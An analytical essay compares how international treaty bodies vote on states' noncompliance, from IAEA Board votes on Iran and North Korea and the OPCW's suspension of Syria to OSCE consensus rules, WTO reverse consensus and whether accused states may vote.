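The IAEA Board and the OPCW's Executive Council have both acted against states by divided votes. In recent cases, only three members voted against, while eight to twelve abstained. The IAEA resolutions won at least two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. But if the Board had needed two-thirds of all members, as the OPCW's council does, it would not have found Iran in noncompliance in 2025 or referred it to the Security Council in 2026.

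### How the IAEA Board reaches a finding

A finding of noncompliance needs only the Board's usual simple majority, because Article VI.E of the IAEA Statute requires a two-thirds majority only for the budget and a few other matters. The drafters wrote Article XII.C, which governs these findings, for states that receive nuclear material or assistance through the Agency. Most inspections now take place under safeguards agreements that the NPT requires states to conclude with the Agency, and the Board can also use the terms of those agreements. In April 1993 it relied on both Article XII.C and North Korea's safeguards agreement. According to an IAEA summary, the Board reported North Korea's noncompliance and the Agency's inability to verify that the country had not diverted nuclear material.

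Showing that inspectors cannot account for material is much easier than showing where it went. North Korea's breach was its refusal to allow special inspections at two suspected nuclear waste sites, according to a press release from the Arms Control Association, an American research group. The Board therefore did not have to decide whether the country was building a bomb.

The June 2025 finding against Iran was also about cooperation. In the resolution, the IAEA (2025) complained that Iran had cleaned up locations and had repeatedly failed to give credible technical explanations for man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites. The Board had already adopted five resolutions since June 2020 calling on Iran to cooperate. Inspectors can measure uranium particles, but it is partly a matter of judgement whether an explanation is credible and how long a state should have to provide one, and governments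 can differ on both in good faith.

### The votes on North Korea and Iran

The table compares a 2003 vote on North Korea with four votes on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | State | Decision | Yes | No | Abstained | Not voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2003 | North Korea | Further noncompliance and referral | 31 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Iran | Finding of noncompliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
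| November 2025 | Iran | Demand for information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| June 2026 | Iran | Demand to account for enriched uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| September 2026 | Iran | Referral | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Cuba and Russia cast the two abstentions in 2003, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). The Board meets in private, so the press relied on diplomats for accounts of the votes on Iran. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Russia, China and Niger voted against the November resolution. The same three voted against the next resolution, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026), and against the referral. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa did not name the member with unpaid dues, which did not vote in September 2026.

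Support for action against Iran grew over this period. The last three votes took place in one Board year, so the Board had the same 35 members for each. Between November 2025 and September 2026, the yes votes rose by four and the abstentions fell by four. The September text was also the strongest of the three, so milder wording does not explain the added support. Iran's continued refusal to let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed probably persuaded some of the earlier abstainers. The four Western sponsors may also have lobbied harder for the referral, and the tallies cannot show which mattered more.

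### Fifteen months between finding and referral

The Board found North Korea in noncompliance and referred it in a single resolution in 1993, and it did the same with Syria in 2011. With Iran, it has twice made the finding first and the referral later. The referral came within five months of the finding in 2005–06, but almost fifteen months after the finding of June 2025.

The IAEA's November 2025 resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), required the Director General to report on Iran before each quarterly Board meeting and send the same reports to the Security Council. In June 2026 the sponsors still left a referral to the Council out of their text, although Western officials had discussed one, JNS reported.

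This delay is hard to reconcile with the Board's earlier reading of the Statute. In 1993 the Board referred North Korea "as required by Article XII.C", which suggests that a finding must be reported. In 2025 it made the finding under the same article but put off deciding when to report it. The Board can defend the second reading because Article XII.C sets no deadline, but that reading lets the majority decide when a breach is reported to the Security Council. A higher threshold would not have prevented this, but the drafters could have done so by setting a deadline for the Director General to report any finding.

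### The OPCW's decision on Syria

The OPCW's investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. France proposed a motion in response, which the organisation's Executive Council voted on on 9 July 2020. The Council needs 28 votes for a decision of substance. The motion passed by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Condemns Syrian Regime over Sarin Attacks* and The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons. Russia, China and Iran voted against.

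If two of the 29 supporters had abstained, the motion would have failed with 27 votes in favour and 3 against. Under the IAEA Board's rule, it would have passed even if 25 supporters had abstained, because the remaining four would still have outnumbered the three opponents.

The Council also combined its response to the breach, a deadline and a referral in one decision. As the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) recounts, Syria had 90 days to complete three measures:

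- declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used in the attacks;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still possessed, along with its production facilities;
- resolve the outstanding questions about the declaration it had made on joining the treaty.

The Director-General had to report on the results within 100 days. The Council had already voted to recommend that the Conference take action if Syria failed to complete the measures. In October 2020 the Director-General reported that Syria had completed none of them.

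The sponsors at the OPCW therefore had to find 28 votes only once, whereas those at the IAEA needed a new majority for the referral. Under the OPCW's method, the accused state still had time to comply, but its supporters did not get another vote after the deadline. However, members had to commit to a referral before they knew how Syria would respond. They also had to trust the Director-General to judge whether Syria had met the conditions, which is easier when the conditions are specific, as these were.

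On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. Members had failed to agree on a consensus text. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) describes this as the first suspension of a member since the OPCW began work in 1997.

The suspension needed 68 of the 102 yes and no votes and received 87. It would have failed if 29 of the 34 abstainers had voted no. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that only 136 of the 193 members took part in the vote. The 87 supporters made up 45 per cent of the membership, which is less than a simple majority of all members.

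There is good reason to count votes differently in the council and the plenary. Members of a 41-seat council can reasonably be expected to attend and take a position. In a plenary of 193 states, many with small delegations, setting the threshold as a share of all members would let absences block a decision.

### Restoring Syria's rights

The Conference had suspended Syria's rights until the Director-General reported that the country had completed the measures of July 2020. The Director-General never made that report. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government began to cooperate with inspectors. But 19 of the 26 issues that the secretariat had raised were still unresolved on 29 June 2026, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Syrian Network for Human Rights).

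Members changed the condition for restoring Syria's rights instead of waiting for Syria to meet it. In 2025 the Council recognised that the new political situation had given inspectors an opportunity after more than eleven years of obstruction, and it encouraged the Conference to revisit the suspension if progress continued (OPCW, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025). In November 2025 the Conference handed the decision to the Council, which could take into account "any progress made" (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, exactly six years after its original decision. It acted by consensus on a text with 67 sponsors, according to Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

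The members who wrote the original condition had not provided for a new government that cooperated while it was still uncovering its predecessor's weapons. The condition had looked impartial because it depended on completed tasks and a Director-General's report, but keeping the suspension would have penalised the new government for breaches it was helping to expose.

Although the Conference declared that its solution created no precedent, a future suspended state could still cite it to ask for its rights back on the basis of partial progress. Drafters could reduce this problem by stating in advance which body may lift a penalty early, by what majority, and on what evidence of cooperation.

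### The IAEA votes under other rules

A two-thirds majority of the IAEA Board's 35 members requires 24 votes. The next table applies four voting rules to the same votes. Its last row applies them to the OPCW Council, where a majority of all members is 21 and a two-thirds majority is 28.

| Vote | Majority, present and voting | Two-thirds, present and voting | Majority of all members | Two-thirds of all members |
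| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea, February 2003 (31–0–2) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Iran, June 2025 (19–3–11) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails by 5 |
| Iran, November 2025 (19–3–12) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails by 5 |
| Iran, June 2026 (21–3–10) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails by 3 |
| Iran, September 2026 (23–3–8) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails by 1 |
| Syria, OPCW, July 2020 (29–3–9) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes by 1 |

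The June 2025 finding received 19 of the 22 yes and no votes, or 86 per cent, so it would easily have passed under a two-thirds rule that ignored abstentions. It also had the support of a majority of all 35 members, which requires 18 votes. If all eleven abstainers had voted no, the finding would still have passed under the Board's actual rule by 19 to 14, so its adoption did not depend on the IAEA's practice of ignoring abstentions.

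When a decision requires two-thirds of all members, twelve members can block it by withholding support. In September 2026 exactly twelve did not vote for the referral: the three opponents, the eight abstainers and the member in arrears. The three opponents alone could not have stopped the referral under any of the four rules. The voting models in the previous section showed that a bloc of allies can protect an accused state, but these votes suggest that members unwilling to take sides are the larger obstacle when the threshold is a share of all members.

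Under the OPCW's rule, the September vote could have depended on whether the total included the member in arrears, which had lost its vote. With that member included, the referral would have needed 24 votes and failed. Without it, two-thirds of 34 is 22.67, so 23 votes would have been enough for the referral to pass. In June 2025, excluding both members that did not vote would not have changed the result, because the sponsors had 19 votes and would still have needed 22. A treaty that counts all members should specify whether "all" includes those that have lost their vote, because a government's unpaid dues could otherwise decide whether a referral passes.

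The Board could add findings to the list of decisions that require a two-thirds majority, but that majority is still counted only among members present and voting, so the change would not have altered any of these results. Adopting the OPCW's rule would require an amendment, and ratification could take decades.

These recounts assume that every state would have voted the same way under a different rule, which is unlikely. A government on the IAEA Board that expects a motion to pass can abstain with little consequence. If abstaining could defeat the motion, the sponsors would press that government much harder to vote yes, and the accused state's allies would press it much harder not to. Some abstainers would probably have voted yes if their vote had been decisive. Others may have abstained only because the motion was going to pass anyway, and would have voted no under a stricter rule.

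Sponsors also write their texts with the threshold in mind. If they had needed 24 votes in June 2025 and had only 19, they could have softened the wording, offered Iran more time or delayed the vote. The referral would have been only one vote short, and its sponsors would probably have found that vote, perhaps by persuading one of the eight abstainers. It is less certain that the finding would have passed, because five abstainers would have had to change their position. The OPCW vote of 2020 shows that sponsors can get two-thirds of all members to act against a state with powerful allies, but that case involved the use of sarin, whereas the Iran finding concerned an incomplete account of old uranium traces.

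### Do divided votes politicise findings?

The losing side in these votes has complained about voting itself as well as the result. After the July 2020 decision on Syria, China objected in its *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020) that "Dialogue has been replaced by voting". It argued that forcing votes divided members and risked turning the OPCW into a political tool for some states to suppress others. Iran's mission in Vienna likewise called the 2026 referral "nonconsensually adopted", according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In a joint statement that month, China, Russia and Iran said the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

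A consensus rule would have prevented each of these decisions on Iran and Syria, because at least three members opposed each one. In 2021, members had tried and failed to reach consensus on Syria. The 2003 resolution on North Korea might still have passed, since nobody voted against it, but Cuba and Russia could have blocked it if they had been willing to object formally.

This reply shows what would have been lost under a consensus rule, but not that the findings were sound. A majority can be politically motivated, and there are some grounds for suspecting that here. The same four Western governments sponsored the resolutions on Iran in November 2025 and in June and September 2026, and Russia and China, both Board members, opposed all three. If governments were judging only the inspectors' evidence, their votes would probably not follow their other disputes so consistently. However, this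 applies as much to the opponents as to the sponsors. An ally of the accused state that votes no for political reasons doesn't make the finding less political, and under a consensus rule its objection would block the finding.

A better test is whether later evidence supported the finding. Syria allows such a test because the government that had denied the charges fell. Abdulghany reports that on 15 June 2026 the new authorities amended Syria's original declaration to include facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites that the Assad government had left out. This confirmed a central part of the 2020 decision, that Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. The amendment does not by itself prove who carried out the attacks on Ltamenah, a finding that rests on the investigators' report. But it shows that a divisive finding can still be largely correct, and that requiring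 consensus would have meant missing a real breach.

There is no such check for Iran yet. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and the dispute over uranium traces is unresolved. One case also cannot show how often findings adopted by a divided vote are correct, particularly since the OPCW required a higher majority than the IAEA does.

The charge of politicisation is more convincing when it is about timing. The Board found a breach in June 2025, voted on Iran twice more without referring it, and then referred it in September 2026 for largely the same breach. The sponsors may have had good reasons to wait, such as leaving room for diplomacy, but those reasons are political. They cannot easily claim that a referral follows from the Statute while holding it back until it is useful. Reporting every finding within a fixed period would answer this criticism, but it would also remove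 some of the sponsors' leverage over the accused state.

Divided votes can also affect how the accused state behaves. JNS reported that Iran had responded to earlier rebukes by expanding its nuclear programme or limiting cooperation. Iran might find a unanimous condemnation harder to dismiss, since it could not claim that other governments shared its view. But Iran suspended cooperation in 2025 after Israeli and American air strikes, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the vote from that of the bombing. The Board also could not get a unanimous finding, so it had to choose between adopting one with 19 votes, continuing to negotiate for more, and settling for another request that Iran cooperate.

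## Findings by consensus, and rules that reverse the default

A consensus rule would have blocked the decisions on Iran and Syria, but the compliance committee of the ozone treaty works by consensus and has adopted more than a thousand recommendations. This works largely because the stakes are low and a state that admits a problem may get help. Elsewhere, negotiators have tried to stop one state from blocking a decision, with rules that let the decision pass over the accused state's objection or let it stand unless members agree to reject it.

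### How a text passes without a vote

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states that includes Russia and the United States, decides nearly everything by consensus. Under its *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006), a state submits a written draft, which the other states receive as soon as possible. They discuss it, often in a working group, before the chair puts it forward for adoption. A state that misses the meeting does not block the decision.

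Most of the bargaining happens before the meeting. UN Geneva (2024) describes the process in the UN Security Council, which votes on its resolutions but negotiates their wording in much the same way. The penholder, the member in charge of a text, circulates a "zero draft", collects comments by email, in person or on WhatsApp, and then revises the draft.

Once a text seems ready, the chair or sponsor can use a silence procedure, which treats the text as agreed if nobody objects by a deadline. This favours adoption, because a government with mild doubts has to put its objection on record. But one objection can reopen the whole text. In November 2025 the United States put a draft Security Council resolution under silence until 6:30 pm on the 13th, and China and Russia objected shortly before the deadline. Diplomats told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that other members then sent comments and Russia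 circulated its own draft.

The effect of an objection depends on what members can do next. The UN General Assembly used a silence procedure of at least 72 hours during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the UN Secretariat's *Decision-making of the General Assembly by a vote (excluding elections)* (2020), any member could ask for a vote during or after that period. An objector could therefore force a vote but could not block a proposal that had enough support.

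The Assembly's adoption of the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation, shows how this affects a state in the minority. In September 2024 Russia proposed an amendment and said it would distance itself from the consensus if the Assembly left the amendment out. Ebo and Prizeman recount that the African states moved to take no action on it and won by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. Russia could have asked for one, but after the first count it had little reason to expect a different result. Payton, a political scientist, says such bargaining takes place in "the shadow of the vote".

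Governments may prefer not to vote even when they have enough votes to win. Gould (2016) discusses opacity as one explanation for the spread of consensus. Without a recorded vote, a government can make concessions that it would find hard to defend at home.

### The bargaining power of the last objector

The OSCE cannot put most decisions to a vote when consensus fails, so the last state to object can ask for a great deal. In 2023 Russia and Belarus blocked Estonia's bid to chair the organisation in 2024, and members settled on Malta, which is not in NATO. Russia also blocked new three-year terms for the four most senior officials. According to *Cohabitation with the Aggressor*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, the members compromised on one year. The shorter terms also gave Russia a chance to bargain again when they expired.

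Russia's position was strong because the chair, the officials' terms and the budget were all about to lapse, and the other states needed a decision more than Russia did. Field missions are vulnerable in the same way, since their mandates lapse unless states agree to extend them. Friesendorf and Wolff recount in *Options for dealing with Russia in the OSCE* (2022) that Russia ended the organisation's observation mission on the Russian-Ukrainian border in 2021 and refused to extend its monitoring mission in Ukraine in 2022. That spring the OSCE operated by default on monthly allocations based on the previous year's budget, so it could still pay its staff.

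When decisions require consensus, the last objector has even more leverage over a finding of noncompliance than over a budget if it is the accused state. Every state loses something if there is no budget, but the accused loses nothing if there is no finding. It therefore has no reason to compromise unless it fears something worse outside the council, such as sanctions by individual states. It could also let the finding pass and record its disagreement, as the United States did in July 2025 with four paragraphs of a UN report on cybersecurity, but a government accused of hiding a weapons programme is unlikely to do so.

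### The Montreal Protocol's committee

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The plenary elects ten states to its Implementation Committee for two years, taking geographical balance into account. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, the procedure the parties adopted in 1992, sets no voting threshold for the committee, which is to seek an "amicable solution".

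Cases reach the committee by three routes:

- Another party can submit its concerns in writing, with information to support them.
- The secretariat can pass on a possible breach that it noticed while preparing its reports and could not resolve with the state concerned.
- A state can report itself if it has made its "best, bona fide efforts" and still cannot comply fully.

When one party accuses another, the secretariat sends the accused a copy within two weeks, and the accused normally has three months to reply. The committee, which usually meets twice a year, can ask for more information but needs a state's invitation to gather it on that state's territory. It then sends its report to the plenary at least six weeks before the parties meet. The report can recommend measures, and the plenary decides which steps to call for, including help for the state in difficulty. States involved in a case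 take no part in adopting the recommendation, so the accused cannot block consensus in the committee.

The Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* had reached at least entry 1,075 by 2025, or about 14 for each of the committee's first 75 meetings. The number of breaches is smaller, because one case can produce several recommendations and some entries do not concern a breach. Entry 1,075 deals with Armenia's request to revise its figures for 2020–22, the baseline for its later cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants. The committee found the supporting information insufficient.

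A typical problem is a missing report. Côte d'Ivoire had not submitted its 2023 data on hydrofluorocarbons, and both the committee and the plenary urged it to do so. After it sent the figures, the committee noted this "with appreciation" in its *Conclusions, recommendations and draft decisions adopted by the Implementation Committee*. More serious cases go through the same process. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the plenary adopted decisions on noncompliance by Mali and North Korea in 2025, and the committee put both cases on the agenda of its next meeting.

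The stakes and the available funding help to explain the difference. Importing too much refrigerant does not endanger a country's neighbours, and the likely response is a request for data or a plan to return to compliance. By 2014 donors had provided over $3 billion through the treaty's Multilateral Fund to help developing countries phase out the chemicals, and the committee exchanges information with the body that runs the fund. A government that admits a problem may therefore get assistance rather than the referral it could expect for admitting to undeclared uranium.

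Self-reporting also avoids much of the dispute over facts, since the case often rests on the state's own figures. For the same reason, the procedure is less suited to dealing with deliberate concealment. The parties recognised that help might not always be enough. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/10*, they asked the committee to recommend measures to protect the treaty's integrity when a state shows "a persistent pattern of non-compliance", taking into account the state's progress and any assistance it has received.

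The committee's small size also helps, but less. If each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a draft, ten members reach consensus 82 per cent of the time (0.98^10), but 57 members do so only 32 per cent of the time. In a nuclear case, a ten-member committee could still find consensus just as hard to reach if one member were a close ally of the accused.

### Consensus minus one

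The OSCE's predecessor, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), created an exception to its consensus rule in Prague in January 1992. In cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments, the other states could act without the consent of the state concerned. The CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992) limited such action to political declarations and other political steps outside that state's territory, so members could use the rule to condemn or exclude a state but not to send inspectors into it.

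Within months, the CSCE applied the rule to Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. On 12 May 1992 it removed Yugoslavia's right to take part in decisions on the crises in its present and former territory. In a statement attached to Djoric's *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (1992), the Yugoslav foreign ministry complained that it could "neither accept" the decision "nor prevent its adoption", and accused the CSCE of turning from dialogue to punishment. China made a similar complaint about the OPCW in 2020.

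In July members suspended Yugoslavia altogether, just in time to keep it out of a summit in Helsinki. They promised to review the suspension by 13 October, but Yugoslavia did not return until November 2000, after Slobodan Milošević had lost power. According to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*, this is the only time members have used the exception, which is accurate only if the May and July decisions are counted together.

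Consensus minus one works against a state without allies, but a single ally can block the decision. Just Security's *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions*, written after the 2023 dispute, points out that Russia can rely on Belarus. Friesendorf and Wolff note that Yugoslavia, by comparison, had no strong allies in 1992 and was not a powerful member. The rule would not have been enough for the findings against Iran and Syria either, because three states opposed each one.

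Since December 1992, a rule called consensus minus two has allowed members to direct two states in a dispute to seek conciliation, even if neither consents. The rule sets aside only the objections of the two disputants, so an ally with no part in the dispute can still block the decision. Members have never used it, which Friesendorf and Wolff attribute to its complexity and to political opposition.

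Drafters could let decisions pass despite more objections, but the rule would then become an ordinary qualified majority. The OPCW Council's two-thirds rule already lets a decision pass when 13 of the 41 members withhold their support, so it could be called consensus minus thirteen. Such an exception is also hard to add later. Changing the OSCE's consensus principle, for example, would itself require consensus, which Just Security describes as almost certainly impossible.

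The OSCE has had more success gathering facts. The Moscow Mechanism of 1991 allows states to send independent experts to investigate human rights violations, if necessary without the accused state's consent. Members had used it ten times by May 2022, most recently when 45 of them started an inquiry into Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia could not prevent a highly critical report, but it could still block any decision based on it.

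### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes much further. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel of experts ruled on a dispute, but the ruling took effect only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing state could block it. *Arrested Norm Development*, an article on WTO law, recounts that in 1988 the European Economic Community admitted that this veto might seem "illogical". The United States responded to such blocking by threatening unilateral trade sanctions, which worried its trading partners enough to make a stricter system attractive.

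Under the WTO's rules, members adopt a panel's report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. This rule is called reverse or negative consensus. Adoption is practically automatic because the winning state would have to join in rejecting a report in its favor. The same rule applies when members decide whether to set up a panel, so the responding state cannot stop the case from starting.

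The system was still vulnerable because members appointed judges to the Appellate Body, which heard appeals, by ordinary consensus. The United States refused to let the selection of new judges begin, so vacancies went unfilled as terms expired, and the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019. In February 2020, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) complained that the body had repeatedly broken its own rules, for example by missing the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals.

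The effect extended to rulings in disputes that did not involve the United States. A panel's report cannot be adopted while an appeal is pending, so an appeal that nobody can hear suspends adoption indefinitely. A losing state could therefore block a ruling by appealing, almost as it could under GATT.

The drafters had removed the veto at the end of the process but left it in place at an earlier step on which the rest depended. They could have prevented one member from shutting down appeals by letting judges stay in office until members chose successors, or by making a ruling final if the appeal body failed to decide in time. The first rule would have given a majority content with the sitting judges no reason to replace them, and the second might have made a wrong ruling final without an appeal.

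Under reverse consensus, an inspectors' finding would stand unless every member of the treaty council rejected it. The accusing state would presumably never reject it, so in practice the inspectors would decide and the council would have almost no role. A misleading report would then lead directly to a wrong finding. States might accept this for tariffs, where the loser can usually change a policy or put up with retaliation. They are less likely to accept it for findings that can lead to Security Council sanctions.

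### Votes to start or stop an inspection

A treaty can reverse the default without requiring unanimity to overturn it. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention does this for challenge inspections, which one party can request at a site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours to stop it. The Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

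The CTBT, which is not in force, does the opposite. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve an on-site inspection.

Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection cannot be blocked if 11 members do not vote to stop it, because the remaining 30 are too few. If the requesting state has a seat, it needs ten others, or nine if the inspected state also has a seat, because neither may vote. These members do not have to support the request openly, since they can abstain or be absent. Under the CTBT, the requesting state would need 30 yes votes, including its own if it has a seat, and an abstention would have the same effect as a no vote.

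| Rule | Members needed for the decision to stand | Members that can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus (OSCE, 57 states) | All 57 must refrain from objecting | 1 |
| Consensus minus one (OSCE) | The 56 others must refrain from objecting | 1, other than the accused |
| 30 votes to start (CTBT, 51 seats) | 30 must vote yes | 22, by withholding support |
| Three-quarters to stop (OPCW, 41 seats) | 11 must refrain from voting to stop | 31, by voting to stop |
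| Reverse consensus (WTO) | 1 must refuse to reject | Every member, including the winner |

The IAEA Board's vote on Iran in June 2025 illustrates how much the inspection rules differ. The Board voted 19–3, and the other 13 members abstained or did not vote. If the vote had been on an inspection and governments had taken the same positions, the request would have failed by two votes under the CTBT's fraction, which would require 21 of the Board's 35 votes. Under the chemical weapons rule, opponents would have needed 27 votes to stop the inspection, and they would have had only 16 even if all 13 had joined them.

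A low bar also makes abuse easier. A state could request an inspection to look at a rival's military or commercial secrets, and eleven sympathetic or indifferent members would be enough to protect the request. This risk is a good reason to limit what inspectors may see, and partly explains why some governments want a positive vote before an inspection begins.

Even so, it makes sense to require less support for an inspection than for a finding of breach. An unjustified inspection is intrusive and expensive but can clear the state, while an unjustified finding does lasting harm and may be hard to withdraw. If a treaty makes inspections difficult to start, the council may also have to vote on a breach with poor evidence, which no voting threshold can make up for.

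### What states have chosen

In *Balancing design objectives* (2015), Blake and Payton collected and analysed the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. They sorted the rules into three types: unanimity, majority rules with equal votes, and weighted voting. They argue that states want to keep control over decisions, attract important members, secure compliance and be able to act when circumstances change, but that no type of rule serves all four aims.

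With other characteristics held constant, the predicted probability of a unanimity rule was 48 percentage points higher for security organisations and 36 points higher for economic organisations other than banks and commodity bodies. Blake and Payton interpret this as states wanting control where core national interests are at stake. Banks and funds, which depend on large contributors, strongly favoured weighted votes.

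By contrast, a larger founding membership made unanimity less likely. A large organisation with a unanimity rule risks being unable to act. For organisations outside security and economics and without a major power among the founders, the predicted probability of unanimity was about 50 per cent with five founding members and 25 per cent with fifteen. With more than forty, it was close to zero, and the probability of a majority rule exceeded 90 per cent.

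These two tendencies conflict in a large security treaty. The IAEA and the OPCW, which both deal with weapons and have almost universal membership, chose majority voting for their councils. The OSCE kept consensus and has spent much of its time since 2022 trying to work around it.

Blake and Payton also argue that unanimity helps compliance, because states are more likely to carry out decisions they could have blocked. The argument is persuasive for new commitments, which a government can refuse if it does not intend to keep them. It is less persuasive for a finding that a state has already broken a commitment, because the accused state would block it.

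The data also do not show directly how states design compliance councils. Blake and Payton recorded the rule for ordinary decisions in each organisation's highest body, usually the plenary, when the organisation was founded. An organisation that makes policy by majority in its plenary may use a stricter rule in its executive organ, or a reversed one for inspections. Gould notes that the data do not code consensus explicitly, so they provide little information about how often members with a majority rule choose not to use it.

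## Whether the accused state may vote

If a council decides by consensus or unanimity, an accused state with a vote can block any finding against itself. Under a majority rule, its vote is one among dozens and seldom changes the result. Many treaties nevertheless remove the accused state's vote, and usually the accuser's as well. In two recent aviation cases, only the accusers lost votes under this rule, because the accused states already had none.

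### The Mosul opinion of 1925

A rule that removes the vote of whichever council member is accused treats all members alike, so the sovereign equality of states does not determine whether the accused may vote. Article IV.C of the IAEA Statute, for example, bases the Agency on the sovereign equality of its members. Governments often conclude from this principle that every council member must have a vote on everything, which conflicts with the idea that nobody should judge their own case.

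The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), considered the problem in a border dispute between Britain and Turkey. Völkerrechtsblog's *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ’s interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* recounts that the two states could not agree on Mosul, an Ottoman province that British forces had occupied at the end of the First World War. The treaty left the question to the Council of the League of Nations. Britain was a permanent member of the Council, and Turkey, which had not yet joined the League, had a seat for this case. The Council asked the Court whether its decision had to be unanimous and whether the two parties could vote on it.

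In its advisory opinion of 21 November 1925, the Court said that the Council's decision had to be unanimous. The parties could vote, but their votes would not count toward unanimity. The Court reasoned that the League could hardly settle questions of world peace against the will of the members that would bear most of the consequences. It excluded the parties' votes from the count based on the rule that "no one can be judge in his own suit" and on the Covenant, the League's founding treaty.

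Völkerrechtsblog objects to this reasoning because, if the maxim applied to political disputes, the votes of states affected by a decision could never count. It adds that Article 15 of the Covenant, which excluded the parties' votes, concerned recommendations, whereas the Mosul decision would be binding. The first objection goes too far, since many states can be affected by a decision without being parties to the dispute. The second is more serious, but the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Interpretation of the Treaty of Lausanne, Article 3, paragraph 2* (1929), a law report of the case, also lists Article 16(4) among the provisions at issue. That paragraph allowed the Council to expel a member without that member's agreement, and expulsion was more than a recommendation.

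In December the Council voted on whether to adopt the opinion. Turkey's delegate, Munir Bey, complained that the Council's members were diplomats and politicians who ought to represent their own countries, not judge others. According to The Spectator (1925), the British delegate did not vote, while Munir Bey voted "ostentatiously". The Council did not count his vote and declared the result unanimous, applying the new rule to the vote on whether to adopt it. Later that month it awarded most of the province to Iraq, which Britain governed under a League mandate.

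### Four answers in treaty texts

Later treaties exclude the parties completely, exclude them from some decisions, let them vote, or let them vote but set the threshold so that they cannot block a decision alone.

| Body | Who loses the vote | On which decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICAO Council | All parties | Disputes between member states |
| Montreal Protocol committee | All states involved | Recommendations on their case |
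| OPCW Executive Council | The inspected and requesting states | Stopping a challenge inspection |
| UN Security Council | All parties | Peaceful settlement, but not enforcement |
| IAEA Board | Nobody | None |
| Joint Commission of the Iran nuclear deal | Nobody, but five of eight votes are enough | Access to suspect sites |

Articles 53 and 84 of the Chicago Convention bar members of the ICAO Council from voting on disputes to which they are parties. Article 53 also lets any state take part without a vote when a question especially affects its interests. Ukraine was not a Council member but attended because of its stake in the matter when the Council discussed the Russian invasion in February 2022 (ICAO 2022). The Montreal Protocol's procedure similarly lets a state take part in discussing its case but not in drafting or adopting the recommendation.

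The ICAO exclusion applies only to disputes. According to a decision published by ICAO, the Council agreed in June 2025 to report North Korea to the Assembly for an "infraction" of the Convention over interference with satellite navigation. It acted under Article 54(k), without using the dispute procedure. North Korea had no seat on the Council, but a member in the same position could argue that it was free to vote because there was no dispute. The exclusion in the chemical weapons treaty is also limited. Article IX(17) excludes the inspected state from the three-quarters vote to stop an inspection, but Article VIII does not exclude it when the treaty's Executive Council later decides on its compliance.

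Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council decides on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, for instance by recommending negotiations. The duty does not extend to the more threatening enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

States now rarely observe even this limited duty. In 1960 Argentina did not vote on its own complaint that Israel had violated its sovereignty by abducting the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, but clear examples since then are hard to find. In January 1992 Britain, France and the United States voted for Resolution 731, which urged Libya to respond to their own requests over the bombing of two airliners. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the referendum in Crimea, although the draft did not invoke Chapter VII.

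The wording makes the duty to abstain easy to avoid. The Charter defines neither "dispute" nor "party", and a resolution need not name the chapter it is based on. A member that wants to vote can call the matter a "situation" or say that the dispute is between other states. In practice, the members decide whether to enforce the rule.

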